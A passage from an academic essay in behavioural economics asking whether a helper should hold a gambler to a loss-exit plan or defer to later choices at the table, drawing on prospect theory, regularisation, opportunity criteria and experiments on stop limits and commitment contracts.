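Suppose the gambler values the second $10 as much as the first, but would still rather have a sure $10 than an even chance of $20. A person can consistently have this preference in every similar choice. A helper who has removed the weights, loss aversion and curvature would value the two options equally, and would recommend the gamble if its prize rose to $20.01. Thoma thinks a helper who wants to avoid paternalism should defer to a person's own attitude to risk wherever rationality permits more than one, and should correct as little as possible.

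But a helper who makes a lighter correction must still decide whether to keep the plan or the choices at the table, since changing either to match the other would make the gambler consistent. Either the plan or the choices could belong to someone with consistent values, as the two people who satisfy Hammond's axioms show. A rule of changing as little as possible would need a way to measure which change is smaller.

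Sugden defends a more modest interpretation of what Bleichrodt and colleagues did, which he calls "regularisation". A health service has to divide its budget between patients, and citizens can expect it to justify its decisions consistently. So an official picks one theory to describe people's choices and another that the official's own judgements should satisfy, then decides how to convert preferences that fit the first into preferences that fit the second. It seems sensible that the descriptive theory should allow for people who are already consistent, and that the official should leave those people's preferences unchanged. The official doesn't have to claim that anyone made a mistake or that the result is anyone's true preference.

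Sugden also mentions a more direct method, fitting expected utility theory straight to a person's choices, though the fit will be imperfect. For the gambler, the result would depend on which choices a helper used. The gambler's plans would yield values that favour loss-exit, while the choices at the table would yield values that favour gain-exit.

Regularisation suits a regulator better than it suits the friend. A regulator who decides what casinos may offer has to assume something about what is good for gamblers, and owes the public a consistent account of it. Sugden suggests that regularisation could also suit people who hand a complicated decision to a specialist, such as clients who ask a financial adviser to choose their investments. The gambler who wants another bet hasn't handed the decision to anyone. The friend may still step in but, in Sugden's view, should admit to applying their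 own standard.

### People who revise their own choices

If gamblers wanted their choices to satisfy expected utility theory, a helper could correct those choices on the gamblers' own authority. Gilboa's test of whether people would change their behaviour after seeing it analysed suggests a way to find out if they do want this. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment of this kind with 110 people, mostly students.

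The experimenters began by showing participants six rules for choosing between lotteries, drawn with coloured circles so that nobody had to read equations. One was the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that the gambler violates. For each rule, participants could have it determine a choice for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule. Selecting the opposites just as often would have suggested that they were trying to please the experimenters or save themselves effort.

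Next, everyone made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them designed to tempt people into breaking the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each case where they had broken a rule they had picked. People could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both, or change nothing.

On average, about 85% of people picked each of the six rules, and about 10% picked its opposite. Picking a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. When people saw that they had broken a rule they had picked, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

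The evidence for independence is much weaker. The table below shows what people did after breaking the independence axiom or its opposite, in the laboratory and in a later online experiment with 500 people.

| Rule and setting | Cases | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
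| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In comparison, people in the laboratory changed their choices in 66% of cases when they had broken transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Online, people who had broken independence behaved almost exactly like people who had broken its opposite, a rule that hardly anyone would defend. More people initially picked independence than its opposite, 75% against 25%, so it has some appeal, but that appeal didn't show up in how online participants resolved their conflicts.

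The online participants also took a test with questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If breaking independence were a mistake that careful thought reveals, we would expect better scorers to favour the axiom more, but they favoured it less. Some of the people who left a conflict alone may have been tired, since this happened more often towards the end of the laboratory session, though that difference could be due to chance.

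*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, points to a different worry about the few experiments in this area, which it describes as involving some kind of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck took care to use neutral wording, but anyone who sees a rule next to a choice that breaks it might feel some pressure to make the two consistent.

A gambler who accepts the independence axiom and wants to be consistent could still change either the plan or the later choice, and Nielsen and Rehbeck count both changes as fitting the axiom. They chose their questions to provoke as many violations as possible, so their data don't show whether people generally become bolder or more cautious when they revise. They suggest that researchers could use the same method to study dynamic consistency, the requirement that people carry out their plans. Such a study would be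 closer to the gambler's problem, especially if people revised their decisions after losing some money.

### No coherent preference underneath

Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticise the whole project of recovering true preferences. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) explains their objection. Economists who correct people's choices seem to assume that each of us contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The three think this is bad psychology, because the fact that people's choices depend on context gives us no reason to believe that they contain a second decision-maker whose choices don't depend on it.

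An economist could avoid the inner agent by asking what the person would choose if fully informed and reasoning perfectly, but Sugden doubts that perfect reasoning would produce a single answer. In his 2022 paper he imagines someone whose choice between two options changes with the way an interviewer describes them. When the interviewer asks them to reconsider, the person replies that they have no firm preference, that their leaning changes with the description, and that they see no reason to change either choice. The interviewer can't resolve this with expected utility theory, which only describes what consistent preferences look like. Many different sets of preferences are consistent, and nothing in the theory identifies one of them as this person's own.

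The gambler could say much the same. The plan appealed at the door and another bet appeals after a loss, and the gambler may not see why either has to be wrong. A supporter of the plan could point to the 10 cents that a gambler without resolve might pay for a device to enforce it. Sugden answers that such arguments show what can go wrong for people who consistently act on preferences that break an axiom, but not that people must have settled preferences. In practice, a gambler who drifts between inclinations could still end up paying the 10 cents.

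Thoma turns the objection into a dilemma. If true preferences are mental states that people actually have, everyone who violates expected utility theory is acting against their own better judgement. That is a strange description of someone who calmly picks a sure prize over a slightly better gamble, though it might fit some gamblers. If true preferences are instead the ones a person would have in ideal conditions, they may not tell us what the person wants now. Thoma gives the example of someone who would no longer wish to read if they knew everything, which is no reason to take away their books.

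She thinks people form preferences between options by reasoning from more basic attitudes, such as wanting money or disliking disappointment. If that reasoning goes wrong, a helper can still criticise the choice by the person's own standards, without appealing to an inner agent.

Bernheim holds a view like this. He distinguishes direct judgements, which concern the things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern ways of getting them. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She can choose a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears, and she picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is faulty, and a helper who knows what is inside can correct it. Bernheim would not correct her direct judgement about fruit, even if he found her taste odd.

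Bernheim, like Sugden, thinks people do not have true preferences of the kind economists usually imagine. So even after a helper discards the choices that rest on a misunderstanding, the remaining choices may conflict.

In the gambler's case, this approach has no error to correct. Norma's judgement about the boxes is indirect, and she would change it if she looked inside. The gambler's judgements are also about means, since betting and leaving are ways of getting money, but the gambler knows the possible amounts and their chances both at the door and at the table. The two judgements differ on how to combine a hope of winning with a dislike of losing, and no further information would settle that. Both judgements therefore remain, and Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* ranks neither leaving nor betting again above the other.

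Sugden objects that this framework ranks options only when a person's choices don't depend on context after the helper has discarded the mistaken ones. Thoma replies that this is no objection if we treat P* as a record of where a person's acceptable judgements agree, rather than as an incomplete picture of a hidden preference. I think her reply shows that the framework isn't misleading, but it also means that the friend at the table, who wanted to know whether to let the gambler bet, gets no answer.

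### Judging opportunities instead

Sugden responds with an opportunity criterion, which, as Thoma describes it, ranks sets of options rather than the things people choose. A person is better off with one set than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. We can apply this criterion without knowing which option the person will pick, or whether they would pick the same one tomorrow.

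Sugden's reasons are partly political. He thinks economists should show each citizen that a proposal serves their interests, rather than advise a planner who decides what is good for people. A citizen whose preferences change can still welcome having more options, because they are more likely to be able to get whatever they come to want.

This approach treats the gambler the same way at the door and at the table. A friend adds an option by offering a lift home after the first loss, but removes one by hiding the gambler's chips. A casino that allows a second bet gives people more opportunity than one that doesn't, whether or not they planned to make that bet. A helper can apply the criterion without deciding whether the gambler really wants to leave.

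The criterion gives little guidance about advice, though. If the gambler asks the friend what to do, a list of options doesn't answer the question. The criterion also counts in favour of things that seem to harm people. Ebert and Strack's naive gambler keeps betting until the money runs out, yet by the criterion each new bet the casino offers is a benefit because it adds an option. Sugden could reply that the gambler is free to leave at every point. That is true, but the gambler would also have turned down the whole course of betting if someone had offered it openly.

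A sophisticated gambler who can't commit to a plan stays home because the casino allows people to leave after a win and bet again after a loss. If the casino offered only the loss-exit plan as a single package, the gambler would go in. The gambler would therefore prefer a casino with fewer options, but that can't count as an improvement under the opportunity criterion.

### Whether a binding limit adds an option

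The casino could instead keep its ordinary games and let people bind themselves to a plan if they want to. Whether this gives the gambler more opportunities depends on how we count them.

At the door, a commitment device adds one option to those the gambler already had, so the set of options is larger. After a loss, the set is smaller for a gambler who used the device, because they can only leave, not bet again. If we list the results the gambler could bring about over the whole evening, a free device adds nothing, because anyone could already leave after a loss and bet again after a win without it. A device that costs 10 cents adds only the same results with 10 cents less.

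As the last way of counting shows, the criterion treats every result the gambler could bring about as an opportunity, even if the gambler knows they won't bring it about. The device lets the sophisticated gambler have the evening they wanted instead of staying home.

A supporter of opportunity might worry more about the second way of counting, because the device lets the gambler at the door take a bet away from the gambler at the table. But ordinary purchases do this too. Suppose the casino sells a ticket that uses up both of the evening's bets, is drawn at once and has the same possible results as the loss-exit plan: a 1/2 chance of losing 10 dollars, a 1/4 chance of winning 20 and a 1/4 chance of breaking even. A gambler whose ticket loses may wish they still had a bet to play, but we wouldn't usually say the casino had reduced their opportunities by offering the ticket.

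The binding plan offers the same results as the ticket, with the same chances. The only difference is that the gambler learns the result in two stages and, for a few minutes in between, wants something else. If selling the ticket adds to people's opportunities, offering the binding plan should too, unless a wish that arises halfway through deserves special weight. A supporter of the criterion who gives it that weight would be siding with the gambler at the table over the gambler who made the plan, and the criterion was supposed to make taking sides unnecessary.

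If a regulator instead makes everyone leave after a loss, people who want a second bet can't place one, and they gain nothing they couldn't have chosen for themselves. Under the criterion, then, a regulator should require casinos to offer binding limits but should not impose them on gamblers. Optional limits help gamblers who expect to break their plans, but naive gamblers have no reason to use them because they expect to keep theirs.

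## Are departures from the plan mistakes?

In the two-bet casino, the gambler breaks the plan while knowing all the odds and payoffs. Real people who break their plans may have misunderstood something, such as the odds or how they will behave after the next bet. If they have, a helper has a simple reason to side with the plan, since few people want help acting on a misunderstanding. But the helper first needs to know whether real people depart from their plans in the way the model predicts.

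### Traders who had to set limits

Heimer and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, obtained records from an online brokerage that made its customers state a plan. According to the 2023 working paper, the records cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries, from June 2013 to August 2015. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money. Whenever traders opened a position, they had to set two prices at which the brokerage would close it, one at a loss and one at a gain. They could later move either price or close the position themselves.

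A trader who sets a loss limit of 10% and a gain limit of 20% has a loss-exit plan, because the loss limit is nearer. 46% of traders chose this kind of plan most often, 32% usually set the gain limit nearer, and 22% usually kept the default of equally distant limits. Among the first two groups, about 59% favoured loss-exit plans.

When a position was losing, the traders' most frequent response was to move the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. The pattern was almost the same for positions they had opened with loss-exit limits. Excluding positions with equal limits, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than the loss limit, counting the effect of borrowing. At closing, the median position had a loss limit 5.46 points further away than the gain limit.

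These traders had real money at risk, but they knew they could move the limits. Some may have set a tight loss limit as a reminder to reconsider, without firmly intending to close the position. Exchange rates also respond to news, so a trader who holds on after a fall may have learned something since opening the position. Half of the positions lasted less than four hours, which makes new information a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

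### Twenty-six fair bets

Heimer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which nobody could learn anything new about the odds. They randomly assigned 295 people to three groups and offered them bets with an even chance of doubling or losing 50 cents. One group could take a single bet. The other two could take up to 26 bets and received 13 dollars to bet with. One of these two groups first set the total gain and the total loss at which they would stop, and the experimenters enforced both limits. The other group made no plan and decided after each result whether to bet again.

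Of the 94 planners who chose to play, 84% set a smaller loss limit than gain limit, and 7% set a larger one. The average loss limit was $4.20 and the average gain limit was $7.99, a ratio of 1.9. Heimer and colleagues report that the gain limit was on average more than three times the loss limit, but they averaged each person's own ratio, which gives heavy weight to people with very small loss limits.

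Through the sixth round, people without a plan who had lost their first bet were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to still be playing than those who had won it. Under the planners' limits, those who had won their first bet would have been 3 to 12 points more likely to still be playing. From the seventh round on, the gap among people without a plan was small enough to be due to chance, though by then the first result was less closely tied to how much they had won or lost overall. Of the people without a plan, 48% finished with a gain and 36% with a loss. The planners' limits would have produced a gain 40% of the time and a loss 49% of the time.

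This comparison is between different people, so nobody in the group without a plan broke a stated plan. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, those in this group would probably have planned much as the others did. But fewer of them chose to play, and those who did may have been unusual. To allow for this, Heimer and colleagues removed loss-exit planners at random until the two groups had the same number of players, and the difference remained. In another treatment, people set limits they could override, and most of those who reached a limit overrode it.

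A pair of limits also can't express every plan, such as one where someone plays on after two wins but leaves if they then fall back to even. Ebert and Voigt (2023), in *Eliciting Stopping Times*, let people choose from hundreds of complete plans for up to five bets. Most people again planned to continue when winning and stop when losing, and their stopping point rose as their profits grew. So the limit format alone doesn't seem to explain the loss-exit plans in the 26-bet experiment.

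The test with two single gambles gives some idea of how many people like the results that such plans produce. Of 148 people, 76% took one of the gambles rather than the sure money, and 77% of those, or about 59% of everyone, chose the one modelled on the plans. When another 49 people had to choose between the two gambles, with no safe option, 80% chose the one modelled on the plans. The other 20% preferred a likely small gain with an unlikely large loss. A helper who held those people to a loss-exit plan would give them results they didn't want at any stage.

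### Experiments with different results

Earlier experiments agree more about what people do than about what they plan. Heimer and colleagues summarise three of them, each with two rounds of betting. Andrade and Iyer (2009) and Ploner (2017) found that people planned to bet more after a gain than after a loss, while Barkan and Busemeyer (2003) found the opposite. Once people knew the first result, they took more risk after a loss than after a gain. So in Barkan and Busemeyer's experiment, the later choices followed the same pattern as the plans.

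Barkan and Busemeyer made everyone take the first bet, so their subjects didn't need an attractive plan as a reason to start. But Ploner also made the first bet compulsory and found the opposite plans. Prospect theory also doesn't predict that compulsion would reverse the plan. By my calculation from Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a person with their median parameters who must take the first of two even 10-dollar bets values leaving after a loss at −3.69 and leaving after a gain at −6.03, so they would still plan to leave after a loss. A helper therefore shouldn't assume, without asking, that a gambler plans to leave after a loss.

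*Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (2008) describes two-step experiments in which people planned to decline a second gamble if they lost the first, but often accepted it after actually losing. Some researchers explain this by a shift in the reference point after the first result. But Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024), in *Consequential inconsistency in dynamic decision making*, report riskier choices after good outcomes than after bad ones. They compare two explanations, a shifting reference point and the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

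Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tried to find out which principle people violate when their plans and choices differ. As Heimer and colleagues explain, they tested four principles that together lead to expected utility theory:

- Separability: risks already run make no difference to a choice.
- Timing independence: people choose the same option before an earlier risk as after surviving it.
- Frame independence: people choose the same whether they face a decision as a plan or as a single choice of the same kind made in advance.
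- Reduction of compound lotteries: people treat a gamble in several stages like a single gamble with the same overall chances.

Only timing independence failed. People behaved as if past risks didn't matter once they had survived them, but chose differently beforehand. This fits the gambler in the two-bet casino, who also ignores past risks at the table. It doesn't show that ignoring them is an error. The problems resembled the earlier choice between 2,400 and 2,500 dollars, so the result is also weak evidence about people who are losing.

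### What makes a choice a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misperceiving the options, and would make differently if they perceived them correctly. The choice may be sensible given how the person understands the options. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right and wanting to cross safely. When visitors do notice the traffic, they wait.

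Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, split the definition of a mistake into two tests. First, there must be another situation in which the person would choose a different option over the one they took. Second, the choice must rest on a view of the options that conflicts with the information the person has. Both tests are needed because people can meet the first just by seeing things differently on different occasions, and can misunderstand their options but still pick the right one by luck. If two choices conflict and a misunderstanding affects only one of them, that one is the mistake.

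The definition is meant to avoid a circular argument. Economists sometimes call a choice mistaken because it conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then work out those preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken. A friend who favours the plan could similarly argue that the second bet is a mistake because the gambler really wants to leave, and that we know the gambler really wants to leave because that was the plan.

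Bernheim and Taubinsky list four complaints that a critic could make about a choice. The person may not know which actions are available, may not know where those actions lead, may fail to pick the action that best serves their aims, or may have the wrong aims. The first two complaints concern misunderstandings. The third is hard to establish, because the critic must already know the person's aims. Bernheim and Taubinsky reject the fourth as a reason to call a choice a mistake, and they argue that accusations of "weakness of will" are often complaints of this fourth kind. A friend who calls the gambler weak for betting after a loss assumes that the plan expresses the gambler's real aims.

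By this definition, the second bet in the two-bet casino isn't a mistake, because the gambler knows what each option involves. But a naive gambler in a longer game can make a mistake by misjudging how they will play later.

Real gamblers can make simpler errors. Someone who bets after three losses because a win is "due" misjudges the odds, and asking them one question could reveal the error. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using evidence such as a test of what the person knows or the person's admission that they overlooked something. Without such evidence, they would let an analyst provisionally label a situation as suspect, then check how much the conclusions change if that label is wrong.

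Planners can be mistaken too. A person might set a tight loss limit because they believe it raises their average winnings, although no stopping rule does this when every bet is fair. Heimer and colleagues told one group of planners that every plan had average winnings of zero. About 95.7% of them chose to play, compared with 95.4% of planners who weren't told. The researchers conclude that this false belief wasn't why people played. But almost everyone played anyway, so the information had little room to make a difference. The decision to play also doesn't show whether someone would set the same limits after learning the truth.

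### Asking again after the first bet

To find out whether the plan or the later choice is the mistake, Heimer and colleagues described the decision differently without changing the options, a method that Bernheim and Taubinsky recommend. If the new description helps people see the decision more clearly, their choices under it can serve as the standard.

In this study, 160 people started without a plan. After the first bet, the experimenters asked those who had taken it to name the most they would be willing to lose and the most they would be willing to gain in total, including the result of that bet. Someone who had just lost 50 cents could stop at once by naming 50 cents as their maximum loss, or accept at least one more bet by naming a dollar. Heimer and colleagues wanted this question to draw attention to final results. They cite psychological research suggesting that urgency and compulsion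 make gamblers focus too much on what has just happened.

On average, people named a gain nearly three times as large as the loss. Those who had won the first bet and those who had lost it didn't differ significantly in their answers. Their choices also produced a spread of results like the planners', with a small chance of a large gain. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for judging people's welfare by their plans, which makes the departures costly mistakes. In simulations that use this standard, some naive gamblers lose the equivalent of up to a dollar, twice the stake of a single bet.

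The result doesn't show that people who simply bet again had misperceived something, because the new question is almost the same as the one the planners answered before they started. It asks people for a pair of limits, with up to 25 bets still to come. Similar answers to the two questions would show only that people like loss-exit plans both before and after the first bet.

Prospect theory predicts much the same answers from a gambler whose view of the options hasn't improved. In Barberis's main five-round example, the gambler planned to leave after losing 10 dollars. Suppose the first bet loses and a helper now asks the gambler for total limits. I compared the possible pairs of limits for the four remaining bets.

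| Limits on total loss and total gain | Value after losing the first bet |
|---|---|
| Leave now | −13.37 |
| Lose at most 20, gain at most 10 | −8.17 |
| Lose at most 20, gain at most 30 | −6.06 |
| Lose at most 30, gain at most 30 | −8.06 |
| No loss limit, stop when even | −14.74 |

The gambler names a loss limit of 20 dollars and a gain limit of 30, the best of all the pairs. An experimenter would record this as a loss-exit answer, because the loss limit is smaller. Yet the gambler has already abandoned the original limit of 10 dollars and will abandon the new one too, because at 20 dollars down with three bets left, this gambler prefers to keep betting. So a gambler can name limits with a large gap between them and still chase losses. To learn whether the new question makes people keep to their plans, we would need to compare how many people leave immediately after a loss when they answer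 it and when they don't.

Choosing how to describe the bet is also a judgement. Suppose the gambler brought 100 dollars and has lost 10. The helper could say, "You have 90 dollars. Would you like an even bet of 10?" This is accurate, but it draws attention away from the loss. If the gambler then counts gains and losses from the 90 dollars, they will go home, like the gambler in the two-bet casino who writes off the first loss. The same wording after a win would also make the gambler leave.

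Some evidence suggests that this description would matter. According to Heimer and colleagues, Imas (2016) found that people take more risk after losses that exist only on paper, but less after losses they have settled, because settling seems to reset the reference point. So there are three accurate ways to ask the question. Asking for total limits favours loss-exit, asking bet by bet leads to gain-exit, and asking about the money in hand should lead to only one bet. Someone who thinks asking for total limits gives the clearest view needs a reason besides its agreement with the plan.

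Bernheim and Taubinsky mention a similar difficulty with studies finding that people's decisions vary with the weather, even when the decisions have no immediate consequences. Nobody has shown that rain distorts these decisions and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse. The case for the total-limits question would be stronger if people who chose bet by bet held a false belief that the question corrected. The study found that they choose differently, which meets only the first of Bernheim and Taubinsky's two tests.

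### Mispredicted feelings and cues

A gambler can know the odds exactly and still be wrong about how a result will feel, and this error could count against either choice. The plan rests on a misunderstanding if the gambler expected walking out 10 dollars poorer to be easy and it turns out to be miserable. After a loss, the gambler might instead expect the misery to last all week when it would fade on the drive home, and then the second bet rests on a misunderstanding.

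A passing state can affect what people choose for later. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite Read and van Leeuwen's finding that the food people order for the following week depends on whether they are hungry when they order. People may underrate their future appetite when they have just eaten and overrate it when they are hungry. Similarly, feeling bad after a loss could make a gambler see the evening more clearly or less clearly. To find out which, a researcher could ask gamblers who are planning and gamblers who have lost to predict how they would feel the next day if they left or kept betting, then ask them the next day how they feel.

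The strongest case for distrusting the later choice comes from addiction. Bernheim and Rangel draw on evidence that the brain has a system for learning which cues predict rewards. They argue that repeated use of an addictive substance makes this system malfunction when the user meets cues associated with it. On their account, a drinker who sees a familiar bar decides whether to drink using a faulty forecast of the reward. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard such choices and rely on those the person makes in other conditions, including commitments made in advance.

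If casino lights and sounds affect some gamblers in the same way, a helper has a good reason to follow the plan those gamblers made at home. That reason wouldn't apply to everyone who bets after a loss. People in the 26-bet experiment chased losses while making 50-cent bets on a computer, so the behaviour doesn't require a casino floor or a long history of gambling. Heimer and colleagues also report that two laboratory studies, by Nielsen and by Merkle and colleagues, found no loss-chasing when the gambles had a small chance of a large loss. The people in those studies still responded to the odds and sizes of the possible outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a blind urge to keep playing.

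A person with a gambling addiction may therefore be making a mistake that the gambler in our example is not, even if both place the same bet. The helper needs evidence about the particular person, such as whether they expect wins at the casino that they don't expect when they are away from it.

### New information and changed tastes

A departure from the plan might also be a sensible change of mind. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, ask what we can infer when people choose one thing in advance and another later. They show that people with consistent preferences can switch far more often in one direction than the other if they learn something about what they want between the two choices.

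Read and van Leeuwen found that about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% chose one on the day. Strack and Taubinsky construct a population of consistent people who make the same choices. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility and a 20% chance of preferring the healthy one by 5 units. People who don't yet know which they will prefer choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the other 62% do, then 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day only 20% do, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

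The same could happen at a casino. Suppose gamblers can't tell beforehand how a loss will feel. Four times out of five they will slightly prefer another bet, and one time in five they will badly want to go home. If they have to decide in advance, they plan to leave. Four out of five gamblers who lose will then bet again, and none of them has made a mistake. The plan was the best rule when they didn't yet know how they would feel, and they make the later choice knowing it. In this case, a helper should follow the later choice.

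Strack and Taubinsky prove that, in a choice between two options, this explanation is ruled out only if people who prefer one option in advance always prefer the other when the time comes. The result extends to larger menus if the options lie along a line and each person's liking falls off on both sides of a favourite. In the published version, they note that such reversals are rare. The 26-bet experiment doesn't contain one, since some people who lost their first bet did stop.

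Tastes seem to vary considerably from one occasion to the next. Strack and Taubinsky discuss a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger that measured, on two occasions, people's tendency to switch to unhealthier options. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33, so lasting differences between people explained only 4% to 11% of the variation. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, followed people's plans about rewards over several dates. They found widespread reversals that impatience and present bias couldn't fully explain, and a demand for flexibility. People who want to keep their options open presumably don't regard every change of plan as a lapse.

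Changed tastes explain the gambling results less easily. Boredom would make people leave early whether they were winning or losing, and excitement would make them stay in both cases. In the 26-bet experiment, people tended to stay after losing and leave after winning. For changed tastes to explain this, winning and losing would have to change them in opposite directions. The few losers who want to leave, and the few winners who want to stay, would also have to feel so strongly that the planner sides with them. This is possible, but prospect theory accounts for both departures with one fixed set of tastes. Strack and Taubinsky themselves think that reversals in a consistent direction across studies are unlikely to be a coincidence.

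### Telling an error from a change of mind

An experimenter who records only which option people choose can't measure how strongly they prefer it. Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking how much people would pay to get the option they prefer. In their example, a person deciding in advance would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that the person would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. If their tastes merely varied, this average would equal the $1 they would pay in advance, so the drop to $0.20 shows an inconsistency. The method works only if people pay with something whose value to them doesn't change with their mood.

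Money is a poor measure of how much a gambler wants to leave or keep betting, because the gambler may add it to the evening's winnings. An experimenter could use minutes of dull work next month instead. Before a two-bet game, people would say how many minutes they would work to guarantee either that they left after losing the first bet or that they could bet again. They would do the work only if they lost. Those who lost would then answer the same question again. If the average answer stayed the same, departures from the plan could reflect what people had learned about their own feelings. If people would work to leave when asked beforehand but work to stay after losing, learning about their feelings would no longer explain the change.

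An inconsistency still wouldn't show which choice was the mistake, so the experiment needs a second part. Before they chose, the experimenter would check the understanding of a random half of the planners and a random half of the losers by asking them to state the chance of each final result and predict how they would feel the next day. They would then see the correct chances and what earlier players had reported. Only one bet would remain after a loss, so nobody could choose wrongly by misjudging how they would play later. The experimenter could also ask some people about total losses and others about the next bet, to see whether the wording still mattered once people understood their options.

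If the check led most losers to leave while planners kept their plans, that would be good evidence that betting again was a mistake. If it led planners to choose another bet after a loss, while losers went on betting, the plan would be the mistake. If both groups understood everything and still disagreed, the helper would be dealing with the gambler in the two-bet casino, who has two informed but incompatible preferences about the same bet.

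## Do gamblers want to be held to their plans?

A gambler who leaves their bank card at home is trying to stop themselves from breaking their plan. Economists call it demand for commitment when a person wants to remove some of their own later options or make them more expensive. This demand seems to settle the dispute in the plan's favour, because the gambler has considered both the plan and the likelihood of breaking it, and may even pay to keep themselves to it.

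But this argument works only if the gambler wants the limit because they expect to break the plan. People also accept limits for other reasons.

### Binding limits and soft limits

In the 26-bet experiment, 81 of the 99 people who decided bet by bet chose to start, compared with 94 of the 99 who set binding limits first. Heimer and colleagues conclude from this 13-percentage-point gap that some people foresaw they would break an unenforced plan. The limits made people stop once they had lost a set amount, and also kept them from leaving early with a small win.

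Heimer and colleagues checked some other explanations. Just as many people started in another group, who set limits only after deciding whether to start, which suggests that those who planned first didn't start just to avoid wasting that effort. People also didn't find the version with limits any simpler.

One explanation is harder to rule out. Someone offered 26 coin flips may not think of stopping after a small loss and holding out for a large win until a question about limits suggests it. They may then start playing because they like this plan, without expecting trouble sticking to it.

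Another study gives further reason to doubt that the gap reflects foresight. Heimer and colleagues had 149 people state their limits, then told some that the limits were binding and others that the limits were soft, meaning they could override them. The two groups were then about equally willing to start gambling, but 80.7% of those who reached a soft limit went past it. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment".

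So a person who starts betting with a limit may simply like the plan, know they need help following it, or trust a weak limit too much. In the two-bet casino, these three types of gambler behave differently as the limit gets stronger. The table shows what each one does and how much the resulting evening is worth before play, if the limit covers both wins and losses.

| Gambler | No limit | Soft limit | Binding limit |
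|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to follow the plan unaided | Enters (−3.32) | Enters (−3.32) | Enters (+0.22) |
| Trusts only a binding limit | Stays out (0) | Stays out (0) | Enters (+0.22) |
| Trusts a soft limit too | Stays out (0) | Enters (−3.32) | Enters (+0.22) |

If many people trusted only binding limits, more people would have started when the limits were binding than when they were soft. Heimer and colleagues found no such difference, although with 149 people in two groups they could have missed a modest one. So most of the extra people who start when they can set limits seem either to trust soft limits or not to have thought of the plan before. In the game without limits, 82% of people started, so accurate foresight can't have kept out more than 18%.

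A soft limit harms gamblers who trust it, judged by what they wanted when they made the plan, because they would otherwise have stayed home and instead end up following a gain-exit strategy, quitting when ahead and continuing when behind. Heimer and colleagues have a similar worry about a European Union rule that requires brokers and wealth managers to notify clients whose portfolios have lost 10% since the start of the quarter. Clients who expect to act on the notice may buy riskier investments than they otherwise would, then ignore the notice when it arrives.

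### People who accept opposite commitments

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) give another reason to be careful in *Who Chooses Commitment?* They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer was chosen by 49%, even though it could never pay more and so seems to appeal only to people who want a push. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

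The researchers also offered people 80 dollars if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of people accepted these offers, and those who accepted a contract to exercise more were also more likely to accept one to exercise less. It's hard to see how the same person could need both a push to come at least 12 times and a push to come fewer than 12. Carrera and colleagues found that people hadn't simply confused the two contracts. They suggest that some people misjudge what such offers are worth, and that others may feel pressure to accept.

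They also measured people's wish for help in a way that depends less on a single yes or no. Suppose someone expects to visit the gym 8 times. An extra dollar per visit is then worth about 8 dollars to them as income. If they would give up more than 8 dollars to get it, they must value how it changes their behaviour. On average, people valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, so many did want help. But this measure didn't predict who accepted the commitment contracts. When told that members tend to overestimate how often they will come, people valued this change in behaviour more but accepted fewer contracts to exercise more.

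Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who accepted these contracts lost the equivalent of 8 to 19 dollars on average, depending on the target. They treat giving extra weight to the present as a bias, so the contracts did badly even by a standard that favours plans over later choices. Many people missed the target and lost the 80 dollars. Others put off their visits and then had to fit too many into the last weeks.

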